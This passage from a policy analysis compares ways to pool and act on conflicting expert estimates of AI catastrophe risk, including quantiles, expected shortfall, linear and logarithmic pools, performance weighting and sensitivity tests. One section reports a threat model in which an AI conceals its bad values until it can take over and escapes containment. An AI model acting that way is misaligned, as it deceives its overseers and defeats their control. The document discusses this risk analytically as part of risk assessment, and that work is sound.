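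Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva explain the disagreement in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* with an example of two boys and five biased coins. Tim has two coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy at random and then one of his coins before every toss, about 54% of tosses will come up heads in the long run. But if the same unknown coin is used throughout, the long-run share can only be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%. Marzocchi and colleagues think an earthquake site is like the single unknown coin, so they prefer to report the full distribution. If someone wants one number, they say the mean is no more legitimate than the median or the mode.

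They are right that 54% is a poor description of any of the coins, but it is still the correct probability for a single toss, which is the closer parallel to human extinction. The distribution is more useful for testing models and reporting risks. Marzocchi and colleagues warn that scientists who test a hazard model using only its mean may reject a reliable model. A National Academies committee on government risk assessment agreed that a single estimate can mislead readers and that reports should show ranges. Governments can follow that advice and still base their decisions on the mean.

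Critics of the mean also question the weights in a logic tree. To average the branches, analysts must assume that exactly one is right, so the branches must not overlap and must cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum doubt that logic trees meet these conditions in practice. Musson (2012) replies in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment* that the problem arises only if people think of branches as true descriptions of the world. Marzocchi and colleagues explain that some analysts instead treat a branch's weight as the probability that the branch is the model to use.

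The criticism also applies to quantiles. Suppose two AI experts hold the same theory and both say 40%, and a government mistakes this for two separate theories. With six equally weighted estimates, the mean rises from 10.5% to 15.4% and the 80th percentile rises from 10% to 40%. Either figure would now justify a restriction that costs 30 units.

The strongest argument for the mean comes from the National Academies. How much uncertainty engineers call "lack of knowledge" depends on their model. They can treat earthquakes in a region as random, or they can describe many individual faults whose positions and stresses nobody knows. The mean hazard is about the same in both models, but every fractile can change, including the median. The five-expert case has the same problem:

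| How the analyst describes the uncertainty | Mean | Median | 80th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is randomness | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Five theories, each leaving something to chance | 10.5% | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| The outcome is already settled but unknown | 10.5% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, a catastrophe is either certain or impossible, and the government puts 10.5% of its weight on "certain". The mean probability of a catastrophe is therefore 10.5%, as it is in the other two rows. But if the restriction costs 30 units, a government that decides by the 95th percentile would reject it in the first row and adopt it in the other two.

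Marzocchi and colleagues answer that scientists can clearly separate randomness from ignorance once they specify which data they want to predict, such as a series of years at one site that they treat as interchangeable. Human extinction has no such series. The National Academies instead suggest showing the decision-maker each expert's own mean, which stays the same however the expert divides randomness from ignorance. A quantile of those means would avoid the problem in the table, but it would describe the spread of a panel and so depend on who was invited.

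Engineers have not settled the dispute. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared 30 assessments for critical sites, almost all nuclear, and say that designers may use either the mean or the 84th percentile. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, also list defenders of the 85th and 90th percentiles.

Some engineers use a high percentile as a check on the mean. Thompson, Zandieh and Givler (2021), in *How to Present and Interpret Probabilistic Fault Displacement Hazard Analysis (PFDHA) Results*, discuss structures that cross an active fault, where the ground may shift. Many such faults move so slowly that the mean hazard is negligible at the usual design probabilities, and the models are immature. Thompson and colleagues therefore encourage engineers to consider higher percentiles, or to design for at least the median shift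 that an earthquake on the fault would cause. This is sensible if nobody fully trusts the model that produced the mean. A government could likewise treat a high percentile of AI risk as a reason to examine the theory behind it.

A high percentile can be less cautious than the mean. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve, the 84th percentile is one standard deviation above the median on the log scale, and the mean exceeds the 84th percentile once that percentile is more than about 7.4 times the median. In earthquake studies the ratio is usually far lower. In two of the most elaborate studies, for a nuclear site in Switzerland, the 84th-percentile strength of shaking was about 1.4 to 1.8 times the median. Estimates of AI risk vary far more. In the five-expert case the mean is above the 80th percentile, so a government that switched from the mean to the 80th percentile would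 be acting on a slightly lower estimate of the risk.

### Choosing the level

The five-expert case gives the government no basis for using the 95th percentile instead of the 80th, yet that choice determines whether it restricts AI. A legislature could at least fix the level in advance so that officials could not pick it to suit a conclusion. This would make the rule predictable, but the level would still be arbitrary.

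One way to justify a level is to compare the mistake of failing to restrict when the risk is above the break-even level with the mistake of restricting when it is below. A 95% standard makes sense if the first mistake is 19 times as bad as the second, because a 5% chance of the first is then as bad as a 95% chance of the second. An 80% standard makes sense if the first is 4 times as bad.

At a cost of 30 units, the ratio in the five-expert case is much lower. If the 40% estimate is right, failing to restrict forgoes a net gain of 50 units. If one of the other four is right, restricting causes a net loss of about 24 units on average. The ratio is therefore about 2, which implies a standard of roughly 68%. The 68th percentile is 10%, so the government would not restrict. The mean gives the same answer because working out the right level requires the same information as working out the expected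 loss.

### Values above the quantile

If the most worried expert moved from 40% to 90%, the 80th percentile would stay at 10%. The 95th percentile would rise in this small panel, but in a panel of 100 it would not depend on the five highest estimates, as long as they remained the five highest. A rule that people adopt because they fear very high risks can therefore be unaffected by changes in the highest estimates.

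Expected shortfall avoids this by averaging all the values in a chosen worst share of a distribution. In the five-expert case, the worst 40% of the weight falls on the estimates of 10% and 40%, which average 25%. That is above the break-even risk of 15%, so a government using expected shortfall would restrict AI at a cost of 30 units. If the top estimate rose to 90%, the expected shortfall would rise to 50%.

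Bank regulators switched to expected shortfall for similar reasons. Banks used to calculate the capital they needed for trading losses from a quantile called value at risk, usually the loss they had a 1% chance of exceeding over a set period. A bank could add a chance of an enormous loss without changing this figure, as long as the chance stayed below 1%. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, decided to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of losses, and adopted the change in 2016. Supervisors still use value at risk to check banks' models, because counting the days when losses exceeded a quantile is easier than verifying an average of rare losses.

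Quantiles can also miss combined risks when each risk is assessed separately. Suppose that each of two loans has an independent 4% chance of losing 100 units. The 95th percentile of the loss is zero for either loan alone, but there is a 7.8% chance that at least one fails, so the 95th percentile for the pair is 100. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is 80 units for each loan and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the separate figures added together. Expected shortfall for a combination never exceeds that sum. A regulator who used the 95th percentile to review AI models one at a time could pass two models that each had an independent 4% chance of being dangerous, although the two would fail if assessed together.

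Expected shortfall is more closely connected to ambiguity aversion than a quantile is. Suppose a government thinks its weights might be wrong, and that any expert might deserve a weight of up to one half, which is 2.5 times the original one fifth. The worst case then puts half the weight on 40% and half on 10%, which again gives 25%. Maxmin expected utility over this set of weights leads to the same decision as expected shortfall for the worst 40%.

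The choice of share is as open to dispute as the choice of quantile level. The government would restrict AI at a cost of 30 units for any share up to about 70%, but not for a larger share. When the share is 100%, the expected shortfall is the mean.

The result also depends on what the government averages. Banks apply expected shortfall to losses, whereas the 25% figure averages possible values of the catastrophe probability. In the five-expert case, the mean probability of catastrophe is 10.5% without the restriction and 8.4% with it. Both exceed 5%, so the worst 5% of outcomes are all catastrophes in either case. The average loss in those outcomes is 1,000 units without the restriction and 1,030 with it, so a government using the banks' version would reject a restriction that cuts the probability of catastrophe by a fifth.

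### Restrictions that go badly

Restrictions also carry a small chance of very bad outcomes, so a government that uses a high quantile for the harm from AI and an average for the harm from restricting it will restrict too often. If it does the reverse, it will restrict too rarely.

The pause in the earlier example costs 10 units and has a 4% chance of becoming permanent, at a further cost of 500. Its break-even risk is 13%. The mean risk of 10.5% is below that, and the 95th percentile of 40% is far above it.

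Using the 95th percentile on both sides does not fix the problem. At the 95th percentile, the loss from a pause is only 10 units, because the chance of permanence is below 5%, and this makes the pause look much better than it is. At the 97th percentile, the pause becomes permanent and the loss is 510 units, more than the 400 it could save even if the most worried expert is right. The government would therefore pause if it used the 95th percentile but not the 97th.

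The government also cannot require 95% confidence in whichever option it chooses. In this example, pausing has about a 38% chance of being better than continuing and a 62% chance of being worse, so neither option meets that standard. In practice, officials would have to decide which side bears the burden of proof, and that decision would determine which option they choose.

Defenders of a one-sided rule can reply that the two tails are not equal, because extinction is permanent and affects everyone, while a government can lift most restrictions if they go badly. This is a good reason to assign a much greater loss to extinction than to a failed pause. If the loss from a catastrophe is 2,000 units instead of 1,000, the simple restriction, with its loss of 30 units, has a break-even risk of 7.5%, so the mean of 10.5% is enough to justify it.

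## When to combine the experts' estimates

Combining several experts' estimates takes effort and requires assumptions about how far to trust each expert, and many decisions don't require it. A government can often check quickly whether a decision does by working out the best choice under each expert's estimate separately.

### The expert-by-expert test

In the five-expert case, the restriction's expected saving is 200 units times the probability of catastrophe. The table shows this saving minus the restriction's cost, using each expert's estimate of the probability.

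| Expert's estimate | Expected saving | Net gain at a cost of 0.1 | Net gain at a cost of 10 | Net gain at a cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | +0.1 | −9.8 | −29.8 |
| 0.5% | 1 | +0.9 | −9 | −29 |
| 2% | 4 | +3.9 | −6 | −26 |
| 10% | 20 | +19.9 | +10 | −10 |
| 40% | 80 | +79.9 | +70 | +50 |

If a measure with the same effect cost only 0.1 units, all five experts would support it. The break-even risk would be 0.05%, and every weighted average of the estimates is at least 0.1%, so the government could adopt the measure without deciding whom to believe. The same is true of any cost below 0.2 units. Above 80 units, all five would oppose the measure, so the weights matter only when the cost is between 0.2 and 80 units.

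At a cost of 10 units, three experts oppose the restriction and two favour it. The government now has to weigh their views, and the test has shown which disagreements affect the decision. The experts who say 0.1% and 0.5% would make the same choice, so there is little point in asking why they differ. It is more useful to ask why one expert says 2% and another says 10%.

A weakness of the test is that five people can agree because the organisers invited five who think alike. The test also assumes that the government has asked each expert how much a restriction would help. An expert who puts the risk at 40% but believes a pause would achieve nothing should be counted as an opponent of the restriction.

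### Keith's case against combining

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, Keith (1996) discussed climate change researchers' search for better ways to merge conflicting expert opinions. He thought they should treat the difficulty of merging them as a warning sign and look for a different kind of policy analysis.

One of his reasons is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. Scientists train together, read the same papers and tend to enter fields whose premises they accept, so a view can be popular for reasons that have little to do with its truth. Two of the five experts put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. An analyst who weights them all equally therefore puts a 40% chance on the risk being that high, but a head count doesn't justify that figure.

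Keith also argues that analysts can average experts' estimates of a parameter but not their models of how the world works. If two engineers measure the same bridge and get slightly different lengths, the average is probably closer to the truth than either measurement. The same isn't true of theories about AI. Suppose one expert thinks advanced AI is extremely hard to control. She puts the risk at 40% and expects a pause to remove only 2% of it, because more research would achieve little. Another expert thinks the danger comes mainly from haste. He puts the risk at 1% and expects a pause to remove 60% of it.

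With a catastrophic loss of 1,000 units, the pause saves 8 units on her theory and 6 on his, so neither expert would give up 10 units for it. An analyst who averages their inputs gets a risk of 20.5% and a reduction of 31%, so the pause appears to save almost 64 units. That result relies on both her high risk and his effective pause, but neither expert believes in both. An analyst who has to average something should average the two final savings, which gives 7 units.

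Keith's third reason is that the users of the estimates have different interests. He complains that climate analysts too often prepare the tools for a "benevolent world dictator" to do cost-benefit analysis, when no such dictator exists and real governments and companies want different things. The same is true of AI. The leading country would lose more from a pause than a country with no AI industry, and a government in Beijing might not trust the experts that Washington trusts. A single pooled risk of 10.5% is of limited use to either government. A table like the one above would let each apply its own costs and weights.

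Keith says only that the alternatives are usually more appropriate, and his reasons are weaker in some cases than in others. Averaging is reasonable when experts share a theory and disagree only about a measurable quantity, such as how many advanced chips a country has. The objection about audiences is much weaker when a single body has to make the decision.

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, likewise treats combining experts' estimates as sensible only in some circumstances. Elicitation is the process of getting carefully reasoned judgments from experts, often as probability distributions. Morgan warns that it is neither cheap nor easy, and would use it only when the best available research leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision. Most decisions about frontier AI would meet that condition, because the research that might settle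 them could take too long.

### Why a single decision-maker may have to combine

A government that must decide now can't act on all five rows of a table at once. If it rejects a restriction that costs 10 units, it acts as if the risk were below 5%, and if it adopts the restriction, it acts as if the risk were above 5%. Either way, it has weighted the experts, and if it states the weights openly, other people can at least criticise them.

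Officials might instead take a vote, without calculating anything. Three of the five experts would vote against the restriction, which matches the result of comparing the median estimate, 2%, with the break-even risk. But a vote ignores how much each expert thinks is at stake. The three opponents expect the restriction to waste between 6 and 10 units, while one supporter expects it to gain 70.

Governments have faced this kind of decision with volcanoes for decades. An island authority has to decide where people may live even while volcanologists disagree. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that a formal method of weighting experts was a key aid to decisions during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which they date from 1995 to 2018.

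### Linear and logarithmic pools

The simplest way to combine probabilities is the linear pool, a weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w₁ is the weight on the expert who says p₁. Equal weights give the mean of 10.5%.

The logarithmic pool works with odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The pooled odds are a weighted geometric average:

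p/(1 − p) = (p₁/(1 − p₁))^w₁ × (p₂/(1 − p₂))^w₂ × …

With equal weights, the analyst multiplies the five experts' odds together and takes the fifth root, which gives odds of about 0.024, or a probability of 2.3%. Since the break-even risk is 5% at a cost of 10 units, a government with the same experts, weights and costs would adopt the restriction if it used the linear pool and reject it if it used the logarithmic pool.

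The results differ because the two pools respond to different kinds of extreme answer. If the most worried expert moved from 40% to 90%, the linear pool would nearly double, but the logarithmic pool would rise only to 3.8%. If the least worried expert moved from one in a thousand to one in a million, the linear pool would hardly change, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.6%. An expert who answered 0% would bring the logarithmic pool to zero, whatever the others said.

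Which pool is better depends on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5% and the logarithmic pool gives 3.2%, so they fall on opposite sides of a 5% threshold. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the experts are like the urns in the argument for the mean, and 5.5% is correct.

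The experts may instead have studied the same evidence, and may each have taken account of everything they know, including the other's opinion. Their answers are then better thought of as two noisy readings of that evidence. In two large comparisons of forecasts of this kind, the logarithmic pool was more accurate than either the mean or the median. But those comparisons used questions whose answers are now known, and nobody can check whether the advantage carries over to an event like human extinction.

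Supporters of the logarithmic pool also point out that, when experts agree on the strength of new evidence, it gives the same result whether the analyst pools their estimates before or after updating. Suppose researchers discover something that every expert considers twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so each expert's odds double. The logarithmic pool gives 4.5% in either order, while the linear pool gives 19.0% if the analyst pools first and 16.1% if the analyst updates first.

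This objection to the linear pool is weaker than it seems. If the experts represent rival theories, the discovery is also evidence for the theories that gave a catastrophe a higher probability. An analyst who updates the experts' weights as well as their estimates gets 19.0% in either order.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic pool's result can depend on how the analyst groups them. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of a lesser catastrophe, and another gives 9% and 1%. Both put the total risk at 10%. If the analyst pools only the probability of any catastrophe, the result is 10%. If the analyst pools all three outcomes (extinction, a lesser catastrophe and safety) and then adds the two bad ones, the result is 6.25%. The linear pool gives 10% both ways. Since AI surveys define catastrophe in many ways, the logarithmic pool's dependence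 on grouping makes it a risky choice.

The government can use both pools. Suppose the experts who say 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% share one theory, and those who say 10% and 40% share another. The logarithmic pool gives 0.5% for the first group and 21.4% for the second. If the government gives each theory a weight of one half, the linear pool of the two is 10.9%. If instead all five experts share one theory and differ only in how they interpret the evidence, the logarithmic pool of all five estimates, 2.3%, is more defensible. So the government needs to ask the experts for their reasons before choosing a formula.

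### Weighting experts by their performance

Equal weights are hard to defend if some experts judge uncertainty much better than others. Roger Cooke's Classical Model tests experts on questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. It then uses the results to weight their estimates in a linear pool.

Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes a version in which each expert gives five quantiles for every question: the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible answers into six ranges. If an expert's stated uncertainty is accurate, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest quantile, 20% in the next range, then 25%, 25%, 20% and 5%. The analyst compares these expected shares, p₁ to p₆, with the shares that actually occurred, s₁ to s₆, by calculating

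2N × (s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₆ ln(s₆/p₆)),

where N is the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a score near zero suggests that the expert's quantiles are unreliable.

Suppose there are ten questions, the usual number. For one expert, no true answers fall in the two outermost ranges, and two, three, three and two fall in the four ranges between them. That expert's calibration score is 0.82. Another expert is overconfident, with three true answers below the lowest quantile, three above the highest and one in each range between. This expert's score is 0.01.

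Scoring experts on accuracy alone would reward uselessly wide ranges. The analyst therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher when an expert's distributions are more concentrated. Information scores within a panel typically differ by less than a factor of three, so calibration usually affects the weights more. Even if the overconfident expert above had three times the other's information score, the better-calibrated expert would get about 27 times as much weight. An expert whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off, often 0.05 or 0.01, gets no weight.

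Cooke compares this performance weighting with equal weighting in 58 studies from 2006 to 2021, on subjects such as ice sheets, food safety and volcanic eruptions. Performance weights produced a more accurate combined distribution in 45 of the studies and a more informative one in 56. This comparison is biased towards performance weights, because researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to test the result. When researchers set the weights on some of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights still did better, by a margin that chance is very unlikely to explain. But the quantities that matter to the decision-maker seldom become known during a study, so even this test uses other questions in their place.

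That substitution is much harder to accept for AI catastrophe. A volcanologist can answer test questions about earlier eruptions, but there are no earlier AI catastrophes. An organiser could ask about benchmark scores, company spending or the number of reported accidents in the coming year, and regular surveys such as LEAP already collect short-term forecasts. The answers would show who is habitually overconfident, but they might show little about who understands what happens when AI becomes far more capable than people, which is where the experts disagree most.

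The method's small number of questions adds to the problem. Cooke says ten questions can identify only gross differences between experts. When analysts choose the cut-off that maximises the combined score, typically only one or two experts keep any weight. In the five-expert case, the pooled risk could then be 0.1% or 40%, depending on who did best on ten questions about a different subject. A cut-off that removes only the worst performers would be safer.

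Cooke doesn't claim that mathematics can settle how to combine experts' estimates, and compares the task to designing a bicycle, which has to obey Newton's laws but can't be derived from them. The same seems true of choosing between the pools. Each has sensible properties, and a decision-maker has to choose the one whose properties suit the problem.

### Combining arguments instead of answers

A government could also combine experts' views on each step of an argument, rather than their final probabilities. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) did this for Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. In their model, superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if several things all go wrong, so the total risk is the product of their probabilities.

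Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about three of them. Bostrom thinks a dangerous AI might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, whereas Goertzel expects it to reveal its bad values before it learns to hide them. Goertzel is also more optimistic that people can teach an AI good values, and that an AI without them might develop better ones by itself. Baum and colleagues read the two men's work, turned each position into a number, and weighted each position by how convincing they found it.

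| What goes wrong | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 60% | 50% | 0.1 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% | 0.3 |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 0.9 |
| All three | 51% | 10% | |

The weighted result is about 25%, and equal weights give 26%. Averaging each step separately assumes that whether Bostrom or Goertzel is right about one step is independent of who is right about the others. If instead one of them is right about every step and the other about none, the equally weighted risk is the average of 51% and 10%, or 31%. The truth may lie between these assumptions, because someone who is right about how AI learns human values is probably more likely to be right about related questions.

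Baum and colleagues say they produced their numbers with little effort, mainly as an illustration. They set the probability of every other step in the model to 100%, including the creation of an AI that can improve itself, and think this makes 25% an overestimate, possibly by several orders of magnitude. Both experts could also be wrong.

The model is more useful for finding where a disagreement affects a decision. Baum and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of a major catastrophe could justify extensive regulation, which is an informal version of the expert-by-expert test. With the costs from the five-expert case, both views support the restriction if the break-even risk is 5%, but only Bostrom's does if it is 15%.

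They also consider how strictly developers should isolate an AI from the outside world. Strict isolation makes containment easier, but it might prevent the AI from learning human values. Suppose it lowers the chance of failed containment by five percentage points and raises the chance of unsafe goals by five. The total risk then falls from 51.3% to 49.6% on Bostrom's numbers, but rises slightly, from 10% to 10.1%, on Goertzel's. This fits their positions, since Bostrom has favoured isolation and Goertzel openness. A pooled risk of 25% doesn't help anyone choose between isolation and openness, because it doesn't show how isolation changes the risk at each step.

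A much larger attempt to combine arguments, made in 2022, started a dispute about which average to use. An analyst asked 42 readers of online forums to estimate the probability of each of six steps towards an AI catastrophe. A computer then picked an answer for each step, possibly from different people, and multiplied the six together. It did this 5,000 times. The analyst offered the geometric mean of the odds, 1.6%, as the group's best estimate. The ordinary mean of the same results was 9.6%. The analyst later repeated the calculation without mixing different people's answers.

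| How the answers were multiplied | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed across people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

A government with a break-even risk of 5% would restrict AI if it used either mean, but not if it used either geometric mean. At a break-even risk of 15%, it would restrict AI only if it used the mean and kept each person's answers together.

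Critics of the 1.6% figure said that nobody should use it to place bets. One imagined a gamble that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, where the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The gamble is worth taking at the mean chance of 25%, but looks like a bad deal at 9%, the chance implied by the geometric mean of the odds.

Mixing different people's answers caused a separate dispute. Suppose one person thinks each of the six steps is 10% likely and another thinks each is 99% likely. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks randomly between the two people at every step, the average falls to 2.6%, because almost every mixture includes several low answers. Real respondents are less consistently high or low than this. The analyst found only modest correlations between people's answers to different steps and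 accepted that ignoring them might have roughly halved the result.

The analyst's main defence was that no single average should replace the distribution. About half of the mixed results were below 3% and about 5% were 50% or higher, so the analyst urged funders to find out which kind of world we live in. That is good advice when there is time for research, but a decision that can't wait should still be based on the mean if each result represents a theory that might be true.

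### Belief and Plausibility

All the methods so far turn each expert's opinion into a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that using a single probability hides how much experts don't know.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. The three unseen sides might also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers represents ignorance. If someone asked for a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

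Lohn applies this to experts by dividing each expert's opinion into three parts that add up to 1: confidence that a catastrophe will happen, confidence that it won't, and ignorance. The probability depends only on the ratio between the first two, so an expert with 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gives the same 25% as one with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The first thinks there is strong evidence against a catastrophe, while the second thinks there is hardly any evidence. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. These two questions would be easy to add to a survey, and the answers would help a government see whether more research might change an expert's mind.

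The results are less helpful when Lohn combines experts' estimates. He takes two experts, one 15% confident in a catastrophe and the other 20%, and tries several methods. Dempster's rule treats the experts as independent sources, discards the combinations in which they contradict each other and scales up the rest. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance instead.

| What the rest of each expert's opinion means | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
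|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pool | 5.2% | 75% |

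The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure. This follows if each expert has separate evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, since two such pieces of evidence are stronger than one. But the result fails the expert-by-expert test. With a break-even risk of 5%, both experts would support the restriction, but a government using Dempster's rule would reject it. Applied the same way to the five-expert case, the rule gives a risk of about one in 130 million, far below the lowest estimate.

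The result depends on the risk assumed before the experts weighed their evidence. When experts assign all their belief to either catastrophe or no catastrophe, Dempster's rule amounts to starting from even odds, so estimates of 15% and 20% are both evidence against a catastrophe. If everyone had started from a risk of 1%, the same estimates would be evidence for one, and combining them as independent would give a risk of 81%. AI experts read many of the same papers and arguments, so a government should rarely treat their estimates as independent.

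Lohn suggests the logarithmic pool for experts who share evidence and says that the order of combining their estimates doesn't matter. That is true only if the analyst adjusts the weights as each new expert is added. If the analyst pools two experts' estimates equally, then pools the result equally with a third expert's estimate, the third expert gets half of the total weight.

Lohn accepts that having several rules, which give strange and varied results, is an important shortcoming. He also admits that nobody can tell whether Belief and Plausibility are more accurate than probabilities, and says their main purpose is to describe and communicate risk. A government would still need a rule for acting on them. With a Belief of 7.6%, a Plausibility of 59% and a break-even risk of 15%, it could justify either restricting or not restricting. Acting on Plausibility alone would mean restricting almost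 anything that nobody understands, since complete ignorance gives a Plausibility of 100%.

### When full pooling is worth the effort

A full pooling exercise involves recruiting a panel, asking for distributions and reasons, testing the experts and defending the weights. It makes sense only if the experts would make different choices. A government may find that every expert supports a cheap reporting rule, but they almost certainly won't all support a long pause.

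The stakes also have to be large compared with the effort. In the five-expert case, the restriction saves 21 units on average. If it costs 10 units, a government that wrongly rejects it loses an expected 11. If it costs 20, the expected difference between the two choices is only about one unit. A small improvement in the weights might reverse that decision but would gain almost nothing.

Pooling is more useful if the organisers can learn which experts perform well or which rely on the same evidence. Nobody has a convincing test of how well experts estimate the risk of AI catastrophe. Shared evidence is easier to investigate, because organisers can ask experts which arguments persuaded them and whose work they relied on. If the organisers can learn neither, a complicated formula adds little to a simple average.

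Finally, the experts' estimates should be combined only if someone needs a single answer. A national regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs one, but governments negotiating a joint pause may not, since they can support the same agreement while believing quite different things about the risk. A regulator acting alone could group its experts by theory, average the estimates across theories and publish each expert's preferred choice next to the result.

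## Testing whether the decision survives other assumptions

Every number in the five-expert case could be wrong, but only some errors would change what the government should do. Suppose the restriction costs 10 units and the most worried expert raises their estimate from 40% to 90%. The mean risk nearly doubles, but the decision stays the same because the restriction was already worthwhile. Now suppose the experts keep their original estimates, but the restriction removes only 9% of the risk instead of 20%. The saving falls to 9.5 units, which is less than the restriction costs, so the government should no longer impose it.

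Sensitivity analysis means changing inputs and assumptions to see how the result responds. A decision-maker needs to know which changes would reverse the decision and whether any of them are plausible, as well as how far the number moves.

### One input at a time

The simplest test changes one input at a time. If the restriction costs 10 units, an analyst could halve the weight on the most worried expert, halve the share of the risk removed, halve the loss in a catastrophe, or double the cost. The restriction's expected benefit would still exceed its cost after any one of these changes, so the analyst could truthfully report that the decision survives a factor-of-two error in any one of these inputs.

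That result depends on the choice of a factor of two. The analyst can avoid choosing a range by calculating the value at which the decision changes.

| Input | Value in the case | Flips at (cost 10) | Flips at (cost 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the 40% expert | 20% | 5% | 32% |
| Share of the risk removed | 20% | 9.5% | 28.5% |
| Loss in a catastrophe | 1,000 | 475 | 1,426 |
| Cost of the restriction | 10 or 30 | 21 | 21 |

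The first row assumes that the other four experts share the remaining weight equally. Their mean is 3.15%, so if the 40% expert has weight w, the mean risk is 40% × w + 3.15% × (1 − w). The mean reaches the break-even risk of 5% when w is about 5%, and 15% when w is about 32%.

If the restriction costs 10 units, none of the other four experts could reverse the decision alone, even by answering zero. A government that is short of time should therefore concentrate on examining the 40% expert's argument and how well the restriction would work. If the restriction costs 30 units, a catastrophic loss of 1,426 units would reverse the decision not to restrict, and nobody can measure the loss accurately enough to rule that out.

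*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) varies inputs in this way for a joint pause by two rival countries, one six months behind the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work could catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. In the main example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries.

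The agreement lasts until at least month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but no agreement is possible if it costs twice as much. Doubling the period in which AI overtakes human experts, from 18 months to 36, moves the end of the agreement only from month 18.9 to month 19.1, but it raises the risk of catastrophe under a two-year joint pause from 6.7% to 26.1%. Testing only how an input affects the length of a possible pause may therefore miss a large effect on whether the pause is long enough.

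### Several inputs together

Errors often occur together, and a decision that survives each one separately may not survive two at once. The table gives the restriction's saving, in units, for different weights on the 40% expert and different shares of the risk removed.

| Weight on the 40% expert | Removes 10% | Removes 20% | Removes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 | 13.7 | 27.3 |
| 20% | 10.5 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
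| 40% | 17.9 | 35.8 | 71.6 |

If the restriction costs 10 units, it is still worthwhile when either input is halved, but not when both are. If it costs 30 units, doubling either input is enough to justify it.

A table becomes impractical with more inputs, so analysts usually turn to Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. A small version can be done by hand, by testing each of the nine combinations in the table with losses of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 units and costs of 5, 10 and 30. The restriction is worthwhile in 58 of the resulting 81 combinations, or 72%.

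The 72% shows how widely the conclusion holds, but it is not a reason to restrict AI because, like a vote among the experts, it does not account for how much is at stake in each combination. If the 81 combinations are equally likely, the decision should be based on their average net gain, which is about 17 units.

A simulation can also show which inputs matter most. One measure is the delta index, developed by the decision scientist Emanuele Borgonovo. The analyst fixes one input at each of its possible values in turn, takes half the total difference between the resulting distribution and the original one, and averages the results. The index ranges from 0, which means that knowing the input would not change the distribution, to 1. Among the 81 combinations, the restriction is worthwhile in 96% of those with a cost of 5 units, 81% of those with a cost of 10 and 37% of those with a cost of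 30. The index for whether the restriction is worthwhile is 0.23 for the cost and between 0.11 and 0.13 for each of the other inputs.

### Models of AI-enabled cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does to get an expected yearly loss in dollars. The researchers calculated this loss without AI, with the best AI of 2025, and with a future AI that could solve the hardest tasks they selected from two tests of hacking skill.

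Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the researchers asked a language model to answer as five invented specialists. In the simulations, current AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The distributions also widened as the AI became more capable.

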